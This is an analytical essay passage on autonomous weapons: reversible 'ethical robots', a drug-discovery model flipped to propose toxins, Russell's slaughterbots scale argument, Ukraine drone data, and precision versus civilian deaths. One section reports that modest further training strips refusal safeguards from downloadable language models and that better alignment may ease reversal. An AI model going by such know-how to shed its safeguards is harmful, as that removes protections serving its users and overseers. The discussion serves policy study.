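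The experiment simplified the problem in two ways. The assistant was given the correct answer, so, as with Arkin's simulated drone, the experiment skipped the hard problem of perception. The red robot also always followed the pointing arm. A person who had lost money twice on Walter's advice would stop taking it, so the aggressive version could not deceive them for long. That limit does not apply to weapons, which do not need the trust of the people they attack.

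The larger problem is that the experiment tested one design, which cannot establish the abstract's claim that the machinery needed for an ethical robot "can always be corrupted to make unethical robots". Winfield later gave a narrower explanation in his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). He writes that making the robot unethical was trivial because its ethical rules took up a few lines of code, which became "a single point of vulnerability". This explanation concerns how these robots were programmed, and a different design might be harder to corrupt.

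Designers could spread the restraint through the whole system so that there is no single line to change. Large language models are a test of this idea, because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and the refusals do not sit in any one line. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modest amount of further training consistently undoes such safeguards in models that people can download and modify. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), finds that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse of such models is especially hard to prevent.

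O'Brien and colleagues had more success by removing text on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learned it. This held up against more than ten times as much tampering as safeguards added after training, and the models were otherwise as capable as before. They could still use the dangerous information if somebody supplied it, so removing the text slows a determined person down but doesn't make misuse impossible.

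The same is roughly true of weapons. The Harpy's inability to recognise a person is a stronger protection than any rule. Somebody could still fit a camera and new software, but that would mean building a different weapon. Language models and loitering munitions are very different machines, so this is only an analogy, but in both cases adding a missing capability is harder than changing a setting.

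### A filter for poisons

A 2022 study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues provides evidence that this kind of reversal is also possible beyond toy robots. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how the study came about. Organisers of a Swiss conference on arms control invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses software to look for new medicines, to speak about misuse. The researchers admitted that the thought "had never previously struck us". To prepare, they took software that penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. It then proposed large numbers of highly toxic molecules, some already known as chemical weapons and others new, though the researchers did not make any of them.

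The company taught its software about toxicity so that its medicines would not poison patients. To filter out poisons, the software needed a description of what makes something poisonous. Similarly, the ethical robot in the shell game had to identify which spot would cost the player money.

After the reversal, the drug software produced a list of substances that somebody would still have had to make, which is difficult and leaves traces. An autonomous weapon can be launched as soon as its settings are changed, because the sensor, the guidance and the explosive are already in one machine. In that respect the robots are the better comparison, even though they never put anyone in danger.

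Failing to prevent a misuse is also different from making it easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on advanced AI, makes this point about the techniques developers use to make models behave well. Those techniques do not stop people from misusing the models, but it does not follow that they help anyone do so. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 abstract makes the stronger claim that building ethical robots "necessarily facilitates" building unethical ones. This is fair for their own robots, because a Nao without the Ethical Layer has no program for predicting where a player is going, and a would-be swindler would have had to write one.

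They also argue that robots without explicit ethics are much harder to turn into weapons, but this argument applies poorly to autonomous weapons. Someone has to subvert a driverless car to make it a weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon is already lethal when built and stays lethal if its restraint is removed.

### Who needs to tell people apart?

Suppose a weapon can detect, attack and tell apart k kinds of target. Its owner can allow or forbid each kind separately, so there are 2^k possible target lists. A weapon that detects people but cannot tell them apart has k = 1 and two possible lists, everyone and no one. If engineers teach it to tell combatants from civilians, k = 2 and there are four lists: no one, everyone, combatants only and civilians only.

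The new software has added two possible target lists. One contains only people the law of war allows the weapon to attack, and the other contains only people it must spare. No engineer can add one without the other, because a label that identifies people to spare can be used just as well to attack them. If the engineers then teach the weapon to recognise medics, whom the law specially protects, there are eight possible lists, including one of medics alone.

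An attacker, however, could already target everyone, because mass killing does not require an ability to tell people apart. That ability always lets an attacker choose victims, and this asymmetry is at the centre of the dispute. As the crowd example showed, software that distinguishes people helps only an attacker who wants to spare some of them.

Attackers of that kind are not rare. The killers at Srebrenica and in Rwanda sorted their victims by hand. Software could take over some of that work, but to sort people by ethnicity, a persecutor would need that information from another source, such as a register of names and addresses.

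Information collected to protect people can also help attackers target them. During the Syrian war, the United Nations gave Russia the coordinates of hospitals so that Russian forces would avoid them. Some of those hospitals were later bombed. Some medical workers suspected that the list had helped the attackers find them, though nobody has proved it.

The counting argument is limited because k includes only things the weapon can detect as potential targets. Software that detects only tanks has two possible target lists, one containing tanks and one empty.

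An engineer who wants a weapon to spare ambulances could train it to recognise them and program it not to attack them, or train it to recognise only tanks. With the first approach, anyone who can edit the target list can order an attack on ambulances. The second prevents this but leads to more mistakes, because software trained on only a few categories tends to force unfamiliar objects into one of them, as Shaya found with vehicles in radar images. It might classify an ambulance as a tank. The first approach therefore reduces accidents but makes deliberate abuse easier, and the choice depends on whether one is more afraid of the weapon's errors or of misuse by its owner.

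Vanderelst and Winfield expect the room for abuse to grow as robots get better at understanding people. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) extends this to AI models, arguing that the better developers align them with human values, the easier they may make it for others to reverse those values. In target recognition, a better classifier makes a reversed attack more accurate, though the gain was small in the crowd example. Reversing the instruction takes the same effort however good the classifier is. Better recognition matters more to an attacker who wants to avoid hitting certain people, such as their own troops.

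### Two replies

The usual reply is that a malicious builder does not need the ethical robot first. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a position paper on engineering ethical machines, observes that people can deliberately build AI systems to behave unethically. Such a builder can program harmful goals from the start instead of reversing ethical ones. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) made a similar point about the drug study, that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. The philosopher Erica Neely, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, adds that almost any object can be misused. Someone could drop a heavy object out of a window onto a passer-by, but that is not a reason to require all objects to be light.

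This reply works well against the fear of indiscriminate killing, since public detectors can already find people. It is weaker where the ability to tell people apart is valuable and hard to obtain. Armies at war train their software on combat footage that outsiders do not have, but a group that captures or buys a finished weapon gets the results of that training without the footage. It can then attack one side's soldiers while sparing its own fighters, and confidence that its own people will survive may make the attack worth launching. Neely's comparison also leaves out scale, because a changed target list can go to every copy of a weapon, while a heavy object falls on one passer-by at a time.

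The other reply is that removing a weapon's ability to discriminate makes lawful use worse. A weapon that cannot tell targets apart cannot follow a reversed list, but it cannot follow a lawful one either. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) make a more general version of this point in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. They write that machines without any capacity for ethical reasoning are also open to error and corruption, so avoiding such reasoning "will not solve this problem". They think ethical reasoning might even make a machine more resilient, though they take seriously Vanderelst and Winfield's argument that it could do the opposite.

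The strength of this reply depends on what each user would have done with a weapon that cannot tell people apart. At the stricter threshold in the crowd example, a commander who would otherwise have attacked the whole crowd kills about one civilian instead of 980, which saves 979 lives. Someone who uses the same weapon in reverse, and who would not have attacked without it, kills about 979, so one such attack cancels the benefit of one lawful attack. But the classifier saves no civilians if the commander would otherwise have held fire, and reversing it adds no civilian deaths if the other attacker would have killed everybody anyway. The argument therefore depends on how many careful commanders and selective murderers would act differently because of the software, and nobody has good figures for either. Defenders of discrimination have the advantage that armies already use weapons that cannot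 tell people apart, so a careful commander whose alternative is a worse weapon is a familiar case.

Discrimination can also be left to people instead of being built into the machine. The crew of a remotely piloted weapon can tell a funeral from a military parade, up to a point, and they can be ordered to attack the funeral. But turning a thousand crews against civilians means giving them all an order that some of them may refuse or report, whereas a thousand autonomous weapons can be turned against civilians by changing one setting and copying it. Vanderelst and Winfield had doubts about this transfer of ethical decisions to machines, and on that point their experiment is more relevant to weapons than to cars.

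### Which form of "inseparable" survives

The claim that the two capabilities are inseparable is false if it means that changing one line of code would make any restrained machine unrestrained. One line was enough for the Nao robots because of how Vanderelst and Winfield wrote the program. Other designs would need retraining, new sensors or rebuilding, and those differences matter to anyone deciding which weapons to allow. A one-line change would also not be enough for weapons that recognise only military objects.

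The argument does hold for weapons that detect people and tell them apart. A weapon that can spare a group of people can also single that group out, because both use the same ability under different instructions, and better engineering cannot separate them. Whatever makes such a weapon spare civilians has to come from outside its recognition software, from a rule, a lock or a person. How much protection that gives depends on how hard it is to bypass.

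A weapon can, however, be capable of killing everyone in a place without being capable of sparing anyone. Removing the ability to discriminate from autonomous weapons would therefore end their selective attacks, both lawful and criminal, but would not reduce their capability for indiscriminate killing.

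## Could autonomous weapons kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction?

A single small drone that attacks everyone it detects will kill a few people at most. To kill as many people as a nuclear or chemical weapon could, an attacker would have to launch a very large number of them together. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known argument that a handful of people could do this.

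### Russell's argument

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, calls a weapon scalable if an attacker can do more damage just by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable in this sense, because a million Kalashnikovs can kill an enormous number of people only if a million soldiers carry them, and an army of that size needs something close to a whole state behind it. Autonomous weapons find their own targets without an operator, so a few people could buy and program a million of them, and the number they could use is limited by their budget.

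A weapon without a crew can be small because it needs no seats or armour, and one that can steer itself right up to a person needs very little explosive. Russell (2022) gave the fullest account of this argument in the Issues in Science and Technology article *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describing a hypothetical quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish and carrying three grams of explosive. A Swiss government centre tested a charge of that weight on a model head in 2018 and concluded that a person would have very little chance of surviving.

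Small weapons should also be cheap. In *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, a 2015 Popular Science interview, Russell estimated that an arms race could eventually bring the price down to $10 each. He argues that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that an attacker worried about failure can send three. If failures were independent, all three would fail less than 1% of the time. In practice they would often fail together, because fog or jamming that stops one drone tends to stop those nearby.

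Russell concludes that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction. "Selective" means that a swarm could, for example, kill all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or all the members of an ethnic or religious group. Those two tasks make very different demands on software, because sex and approximate age are often visible but ethnicity and religion often are not.

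An attacker with a list of targets may not need drones that can identify them. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, describes a hypothetical attack on American officials using the personal records of some 22.1 million federal employees, contractors and relatives that China obtained in a data breach. The drones fly to home addresses and attack whoever comes out first. They only need to recognise a person at a door, because the attacker has already chosen the addresses from the records.

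Russell also warns that casualties could climb from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing a clear threshold. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a drone attack that kills twenty people resembles many other attacks, and the next may kill forty. Autonomous weapons differ from nuclear weapons in this respect, but less so from artillery, which has always let armies escalate one shell at a time. Autonomous weapons would make escalation easier because the attacker would not have to recruit and train more people.

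### A million weapons in one container

In a scenario he calls speculative, Russell describes a shipping container holding a million of these weapons. A standard container holds about 33 cubic metres, or 67 for the longer type. That leaves 33 to 67 cubic centimetres for each weapon, equivalent to a cube with sides of three to four centimetres. At three grams per weapon, the explosive alone would weigh three tonnes.

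The explosive would fit, but the rest is harder to believe. A container can carry roughly 27 tonnes, so each weapon could weigh about 27 grams, leaving 24 grams after the explosive for the motors, battery, camera and computer. The calculation also allows no space for packing or releasing the drones. Nobody has publicly shown an autonomous weapon this small that could search a city. A reader commenting on the online essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* adds that tiny drones have a short range, so a container would threaten only the area around it.

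The argument does not depend on the weapons fitting in one container, however. If each weapon took up ten litres, which is closer to the size of the small drones now flying in Ukraine, a container would hold between 3,300 and 6,700 of them, and a million would fill 150 to 300 containers. The largest container ships carry more than 20,000 containers. A million weapons of this size would therefore be easy enough to transport, but an attacker could hardly hide them in one lorry park, and preparing them would take far more than a few people.

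### The film and its critic

In November 2017, Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, put the argument into a short film called *Slaughterbots* and showed it at the CCW meeting in Geneva. In the film, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills with a small charge, and boasts that $25 million worth of them can wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of the US Congress and student activists.

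Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, replied a month later. Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he praises the film as propaganda but calls its scenario "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. His objections, as Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes them, were to the film's assumptions about people and institutions:

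- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought the film's assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Governments were already working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch small drones, and even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He conceded that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but thought a treaty would not stop them from doing so.

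Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they argued that the record of past arms control contradicted his dismissal of a ban. They called the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer wishful thinking at best.

The best argument that autonomous weapons could kill on this scale is that terrorists might be able to buy them. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell notes that private owners hold some 75 million Kalashnikovs, and doubts that armies could keep millions of small drones to themselves. Terrorists have struggled with chemical and biological weapons partly because no company sells them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about a billion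 dollars and tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances there is, but a member who fell into a vat of the product came out unharmed. A group that could buy finished weapons would not need the skill to make them.

Companies already sell drones that they advertise as able to attack autonomously. World Economic Forum (2022) gives the example of the Turkish Kargu, which reached Libya by 2020 despite a United Nations arms embargo, and says that non-state groups received it. This is weaker evidence of spread to non-state groups than it sounds, because the Kargus supported Libya's internationally recognised government. The case does show that arms embargoes can fail, which is worrying, but nobody has used a Kargu for a massacre.

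Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, predicted larger and more autonomous drone attacks, and eventually swarms, but thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction". By then the two sides in the debate hardly disagreed about the technology. CNAS (2018) traces their remaining differences as much to politics and institutions as to engineering. Russell told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible and that mass production was the barrier. He wanted a ban because it would stop states and companies from openly making the weapons in bulk, while Scharre doubted that states wanted to make them for mass killing.

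### Which swarms would count?

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force, the American drone and terrorism analyst Zachary Kallenborn (2020) applies the label to a narrower group of weapons than Russell does. Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as drones that share information and change their behaviour in response. Drones that people steer or program separately are only "drones en masse", however many there are. He classes swarms as weapons of mass destruction if they are armed, move by themselves and choose their own targets. He considers a swarm whose operators choose the targets morally no different from other long-range weapons.

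Kallenborn argues that drone swarms share two of the features that set weapons of mass destruction apart. They can do enough harm to qualify, because an army can always add more drones, and 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass virtually any threshold. They also raise a moral problem similar to that of chemical and biological weapons, because they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Swarms differ in how they kill, since they use ordinary bullets and explosives, which require no special protection such as vaccines.

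The point about harm proves little, since ten thousand howitzers would pass the same threshold. Kallenborn's case for classing the swarm as a weapon of mass destruction therefore relies mostly on its inability to tell people apart, whereas Russell is most afraid of a swarm that can. Better recognition software would weaken Kallenborn's reason for the label, as he admits, while making Russell's selective massacre easier. Scharre noticed a similar difficulty with the film, whose drones were discriminating enough that a ban might not cover them.

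Kallenborn sees coordination as the main limit on the size of a swarm, because each additional drone produces more information for the others to handle. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argues that this limit is receding, and cites the chip maker Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. A display over the Chinese city of Chongqing used 11,787 in June 2025. But drones in a light show follow routes programmed in advance, so by Kallenborn's own definition they are drones en masse rather than a swarm. In the US military test he describes, 103 unarmed microdrones made decisions collectively.

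Mass killing may not need much coordination. If a million weapons each chose a victim at random from a million people, many would choose the same person, and about 37% of the people would have no weapon pursuing them. Coordination would remove this overlap, but even without it the attack would target about 630,000 people. Coordination matters more against a defended target, where drones that share warnings can change course. It also creates a new risk. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn says that a mistake by one drone could spread through a swarm of 10,000.

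Kallenborn doubts that swarms would make a good deterrent, even though they could easily kill civilians who have no air defences. A government that threatens retaliation has to be sure that its weapons will arrive, and one inventory had already counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market. He also cites a model of an attack on an American destroyer by eight drones, in which about four got through, and jamming could have cut that number considerably. Although four hits would worry a navy, losing about half the drones would worry a government that relied on them for deterrence.

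### What the drone war has shown

States now mass-produce small lethal drones, though not as weapons of mass destruction. For 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. It budgeted more than $2.6 billion, or roughly $580 per drone. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones. Both countries depend heavily on Chinese parts, and China makes most of the world's civilian drones.

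A million drones is therefore an ordinary number for a state at war, and Ukraine's plan amounted to that many every three months. But nearly all of them need a pilot, and armies use them against vehicles and soldiers along a front more than a thousand kilometres long.

The prices are also well above Russell's. In *The Future of Drone Warfare*, Schneier quotes a cost of up to $400 for a Ukrainian attack drone that weighs up to a kilogram without its explosive. At that price, the film's $25 million would buy 62,500 drones. If a quarter of them each killed one person, about 15,600 people would die. At $10 each, the same money would buy 2.5 million drones. The executive's claim depends on a price about one-fortieth of what wartime industry has reached, although a weapon that only has to kill one person could be smaller and cheaper than one meant for tanks.

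Choussat (2026) argues in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* that most of the technology for a slaughterbot already exists, but the CSIS success rates imply that most manually controlled Ukrainian drones never hit their targets. Jamming causes many of these failures, and gunfire, interceptor drones, bad weather and faulty parts cause others. Ukrainian troops have also hung nets over their supply roads, a defense similar to Scharre's chicken wire.

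These losses are a poor guide to how autonomous weapons would fare. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and a weapon that picks its own targets can operate without it. CSIS reports a much higher success rate for drones with autonomous navigation, which suggests that autonomy could make a large difference. Defenders would lose one of their cheapest measures, though autonomy offers a drone little protection against nets or bullets.

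Neither side keeps an advantage for long. The Modern War Institute describes a cycle in which each side responds to the other's inventions. Some drones now trail an optical fibre that jammers cannot affect, and Axe, a journalist who covers the war, describes a spinning razor-wire device meant to cut the fibres, though it may not work. Azerbaijan's drones did great damage in 2020 because Armenia had few defences. Feely, writing for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, quotes Kenneth McKenzie, a former head of US Central Command, who thought the attacker would keep the advantage until armies had networked defences. An unprepared city would be as vulnerable as Armenia was, or more so.

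On the night of 6–7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, a record at the time. Ukraine's air force reported stopping 747 of them, and the attack killed fewer than ten people. These long-range drones mostly fly to coordinates that people have entered, so they already don't need one pilot each. But they were aimed at buildings and infrastructure, so the low death toll is weak evidence of how many people a weapon designed to hunt people could kill.

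Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 is the closest real event to the container scenario. Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and released them close to the bombers. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) compares the drones' cost, about $35,000 at $300 each, with the $7 billion value of the aircraft. The $35,000 leaves out the lorries, the agents, the pilots and a year and a half of preparation. Russell's argument depends on removing the need for people, but President Zelensky said that the operation used as many operators as drones, so the most successful smuggled drone attack so far still needed them.

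People are starting to direct more than one drone each, but the groups used in combat are small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to fly drones in groups, usually of three and sometimes of eight. A crew of three could do work that had taken nine people. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* quotes a Ukrainian officer as saying, "You set the target and they do the rest." In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised a swarm of about 200. In 2021, Russell thought a well-funded crash programme could field mass swarms in under two years. Nobody has publicly shown an armed swarm of thousands since, either because governments have not made that effort or because it is harder than Russell expected.

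The comparison with rifles is imperfect because piloted drones are partly scalable too. A pilot steers one drone at a time but can use many in a week. Ten thousand pilots each flying ten drones a day would use a million in ten days. Autonomy would shorten that to hours and remove the need for the pilots, any of whom might refuse, leak the plan or need rest.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that armies used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones, but that cheap guidance and commercial manufacturing now let them have many accurate ones. He calls this "precise mass". His argument supports Russell's claim about cost but not his claim about operators. Defenders benefit too. Ukraine makes interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, far less than the cost of the long-range drones they bring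 down.

### How it compares with older ways of killing

If an attacker launches N weapons and each has a probability p of killing one person, the expected number of deaths is N × p. Kallenborn puts the deaths at Hiroshima at between 90,000 and 146,000, including about 20,000 soldiers, and said on the podcast that a million drones might match it. That would require p to be between 9% and 15%, which is conceivable against people with no defences, though many would take shelter as soon as the attack began. With 10,000 weapons and the same p, the expected toll would be 900 to 1,460, comparable to a very large terrorist attack. Kallenborn agreed that drones would not match the largest hydrogen bombs.

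Armies and militias have killed on this scale without either technology.

| Episode | Deaths | Time | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shootings at Babyn Yar, Kyiv, 1941 | 33,771, by the killers' own count | Two days | Riflemen, guards and victims ordered to assemble |
| Firebombing of Tokyo, 1945 | About 100,000 | One night | Some 280 bombers and their crews |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 90,000 to 146,000 | Mostly days to months | One bomb, and a vast state programme to build it |
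| Gas in the First World War | About 90,000 | Over three years | Industry and artillery on both sides |
| Rwanda, 1994 | At least half a million | About 100 days | Very large numbers of participants |

A state with an air force does not need autonomous weapons for mass killing, and neither do soldiers who control a population and are willing to shoot it. A reader's reply to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* points out that an attacker who wants to kill everyone in an area can use gas, bombing or a siege.

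Autonomous weapons would most help attackers who lack what the right-hand column lists. A government might have soldiers who would refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and Russell notes that machines are immune to bribery and pleas for mercy. A small group might have money but no army. It would also be the least able to manufacture a hundred thousand weapons, so it would have to buy, steal or capture them from a state that had made them for another purpose. The danger from small groups depends largely on what states stockpile, which is why some proposals would ban only small anti-personnel weapons.

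Death tolls also don't measure every use of a swarm. Russell suggested on the podcast that a swarm could control a city the size of New York by killing a small number of selected people and then staying in place. The buildings and factories would survive, which an occupier would prefer. But small drones would need constant recharging or replacement, and the city's defenders would have time to respond. A government that already controlled the city would find both problems much easier to solve.

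### Does the 1948 definition fit?

The 1948 definition also covers future weapons whose destructive effect is comparable to that of the weapons it lists. Kallenborn, who dates the wording to 1946, finds it useless for sorting weapons. Chemical and biological weapons include ricin, a poison that an assassin used in 1978 to kill one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. If a new weapon only had to be comparable with that, every handgun would qualify as a weapon of mass destruction.

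This objection takes the least destructive use of a listed weapon as the standard. The drafters were trying to separate weapons like the atomic bomb from ordinary arms, so it makes more sense to judge a weapon by what it does when an army uses it at full scale. By that standard, neither handguns nor any drone force that a state has shown in public would qualify. The September 2025 attack was one of the largest in history and did less damage than a single night of bombing in 1945.

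A future arsenal of several hundred thousand anti-personnel autonomous weapons, ready for a few people to launch, could qualify as a weapon of mass destruction, even though each drone is a separate weapon that kills one person. Gas counts as a weapon of mass destruction, although armies delivered it in thousands of separate shells, none of which could destroy a city. Gas also leaves buildings standing, so the fact that drones do too doesn't disqualify them.

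The definition does not depend on selectivity, so an arsenal that killed only the people on a list would qualify as easily as one that killed at random. It also does not depend on who or what chooses the targets. Half a million remotely piloted drones might be as destructive as the same number of autonomous ones, and both would count the same under the definition, although Russell's concern is that the pilots are no longer necessary.

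Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have some legal consequences. The treaties on outer space and the seabed forbid states to station weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the ocean floor, and neither defines the term. Kallenborn points out that the treaties would apply to swarms that counted as such weapons. They would not stop anyone from stockpiling drones on land.

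## Do more precise weapons lead to fewer civilian deaths?

No government says it wants autonomous weapons for mass killing. Several say that a weapon able to recognise its target better than a soldier can will kill fewer civilians. If they are right, giving up such weapons would also lead to civilian deaths.

If an armed force makes S attacks and each kills c civilians on average, S × c civilians die. Precision can lower c, but it does not lower S and may raise it, because a commander with an accurate weapon can attack in places where using a cruder one would be unacceptable. An army that halves c but makes three times as many attacks kills 50% more civilians.

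Precision also involves both hitting the aiming point and choosing the right target. Guided missiles have become very good at hitting the aiming point, but choosing the target is still much less reliable, as the tests of recognition software in unfamiliar scenes showed.

### Why a machine might behave better than a soldier

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, bases his argument on how soldiers behave. He cites an American military survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted to damaging property needlessly or to hitting or kicking a civilian who posed no threat. Fewer than half agreed that all civilians deserve dignity and respect. He argues that a robot would be an improvement if it behaved better than these troops, even if it was not perfect.

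He gives several reasons why it might. A soldier at a checkpoint may die by waiting too long to decide whether an approaching car is a threat, and so has a strong motive to fire first. A robot can hold its fire until the evidence is clear, because losing a robot costs only money. It also feels no anger or desire for revenge when the enemy kills soldiers on its side, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

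Arkin also expects machines to avoid the mistake people make under stress of noticing only the facts that fit what they already believe. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's own system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker would.

Some of these advantages disappear if the alternative to the robot is a remotely piloted weapon rather than a soldier on foot. A Reaper's crew is in no danger and doesn't need to fire first. But the crew can still see what it expects to see. In February 2010 an American drone crew followed a convoy in Uruzgan, in southern Afghanistan, for several hours and explained away signs that there were children in it. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians. Arkin's case for autonomy over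 remote control therefore rests mainly on software being less biased and faster, and it holds only if the software identifies targets correctly. Software also has a weakness that soldiers don't, because every copy of a faulty classifier makes the same mistake.

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law of war "if properly designed, tested, and used" (quoted in Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion*). Russell reports in *Issues in Science and Technology* that American and British delegations at the Geneva talks have generally argued that automating target identification can "reduce risks to civilians in military operations".

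Russia made a similar claim in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's review conference. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can significantly reduce harm in terms of humanitarian law, but gave no figures. The delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The British and American speakers at the same session did not repeat the claim about civilians and concentrated on the law and future talks.

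### A defence that does not count lives

Arkin argues that an army may use robots if they would kill fewer people than soldiers would. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) reaches the same conclusion without comparing death totals, because under just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, a lower total does not settle whether killing someone is permissible.

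They are replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who asked in 2007 who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft bombed soldiers who were surrendering. Sparrow argued that the designers could not predict what a machine that learns would do, that the commander did not order the crime, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that an army must not use a weapon if there would routinely be nobody responsible for its unlawful killings.

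Simpson and Müller answer with the example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, had children abducted, armed and sent to kill. The children were not fully responsible for what they did, but Kony clearly was. People who give a weapon to someone unfit to use it are responsible for the result, and Simpson and Müller think the same is true of people who deploy a robot that is not quite competent.

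Even well-made machines have accidents. Suppose a bridge collapses. If a seven-tonne lorry ignored a five-tonne limit, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge met every sensible requirement and fell in a flood that comes once in 300 years, possibly nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system must have its "tolerance level". They argue that killings by robots may sometimes resemble the collapse in the flood, and that such deaths do not make the weapon impermissible.

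The question is then how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. A robot reduces the risk to soldiers who would otherwise have fought, but its mistakes may harm civilians who never agreed to its use and gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller think that risk must be shared fairly, and that some autonomous weapons will meet that condition. They conclude that governments have a duty to regulate how manufacturers design and build these weapons.

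This is a more careful defence than Arkin's, but it covers only malfunctions. A drone that kills civilians on its owner's orders has not malfunctioned, so no tolerance level applies to it. A regulator would also need the results of many attacks to judge an autonomous weapon this way. Simpson and Müller's own example is the malaria drug mefloquine, which makes some patients hallucinate. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug is too dangerous, because that depends on how many others took it without harm.

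### More attacks, and colder ones

Russell calls the protection of civilians perhaps the most serious argument for autonomous weapons. He accepts that machines may come to recognise targets better than people do, but objects that the argument depends on the assumption that armies will use the new weapons much as they have used drones. Far more civilians could die if armies attack more often, if other groups get the weapons, or if the users choose different targets. In terms of S × c, he doubts that S will stay the same or that the same people will be making the attacks. He thinks both sides in the debate have paid too much attention to accuracy.

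The history of drones gives him some support. The United States used them for years in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where it would have been much more reluctant to send large numbers of troops. Some of those strikes may have replaced ground operations that would have killed more people, so not all the deaths they caused were necessarily additional. But Arkin's preferred comparison, with a soldier in the same place, leaves out cases where there would have been no soldier and no attack.

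Renic and Schwarz doubt that removing emotion makes killing more humane. They accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage and fear, but call this picture of atrocity too narrow. Many of the worst crimes were calm and organised. In the Boer War in southern Africa (1899–1902), British troops under Lord Kitchener swept the country in drives that resembled a shooting party, counted each week's "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared out women and children along with the guerrillas.

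According to Renic and Schwarz, organised killing of this kind weakens restraint. It puts people into categories that hide the differences between them, including differences that would show someone is innocent. It also changes the killers, because orders from above, routine and the habit of seeing victims as less than human make killing feel less like a decision. They think autonomous weapons will strengthen all of these effects, because software has to classify people to attack them. They add that such systems improve by making errors, and that in war those errors kill people.

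Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the software only carries out rules that people wrote. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because engineers train such systems on data rather than writing every rule. Their history shows that people with rifles and lists can kill systematically, but not that software makes this worse. They also concede that systematic methods are not always harmful in war, because the rules protecting civilians are themselves a system. A soldier's compassion protects people unevenly, and a rule that a machine applies every time would sometimes protect more of them.

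### When guided weapons spare people

The strongest evidence that precision can spare civilians comes from remotely piloted weapons. On 31 July 2022 an American drone fired two missiles at a balcony in Kabul and killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda. American officials said his family members elsewhere in the house survived. An unguided bomb large enough to ensure his death would probably have killed them too.

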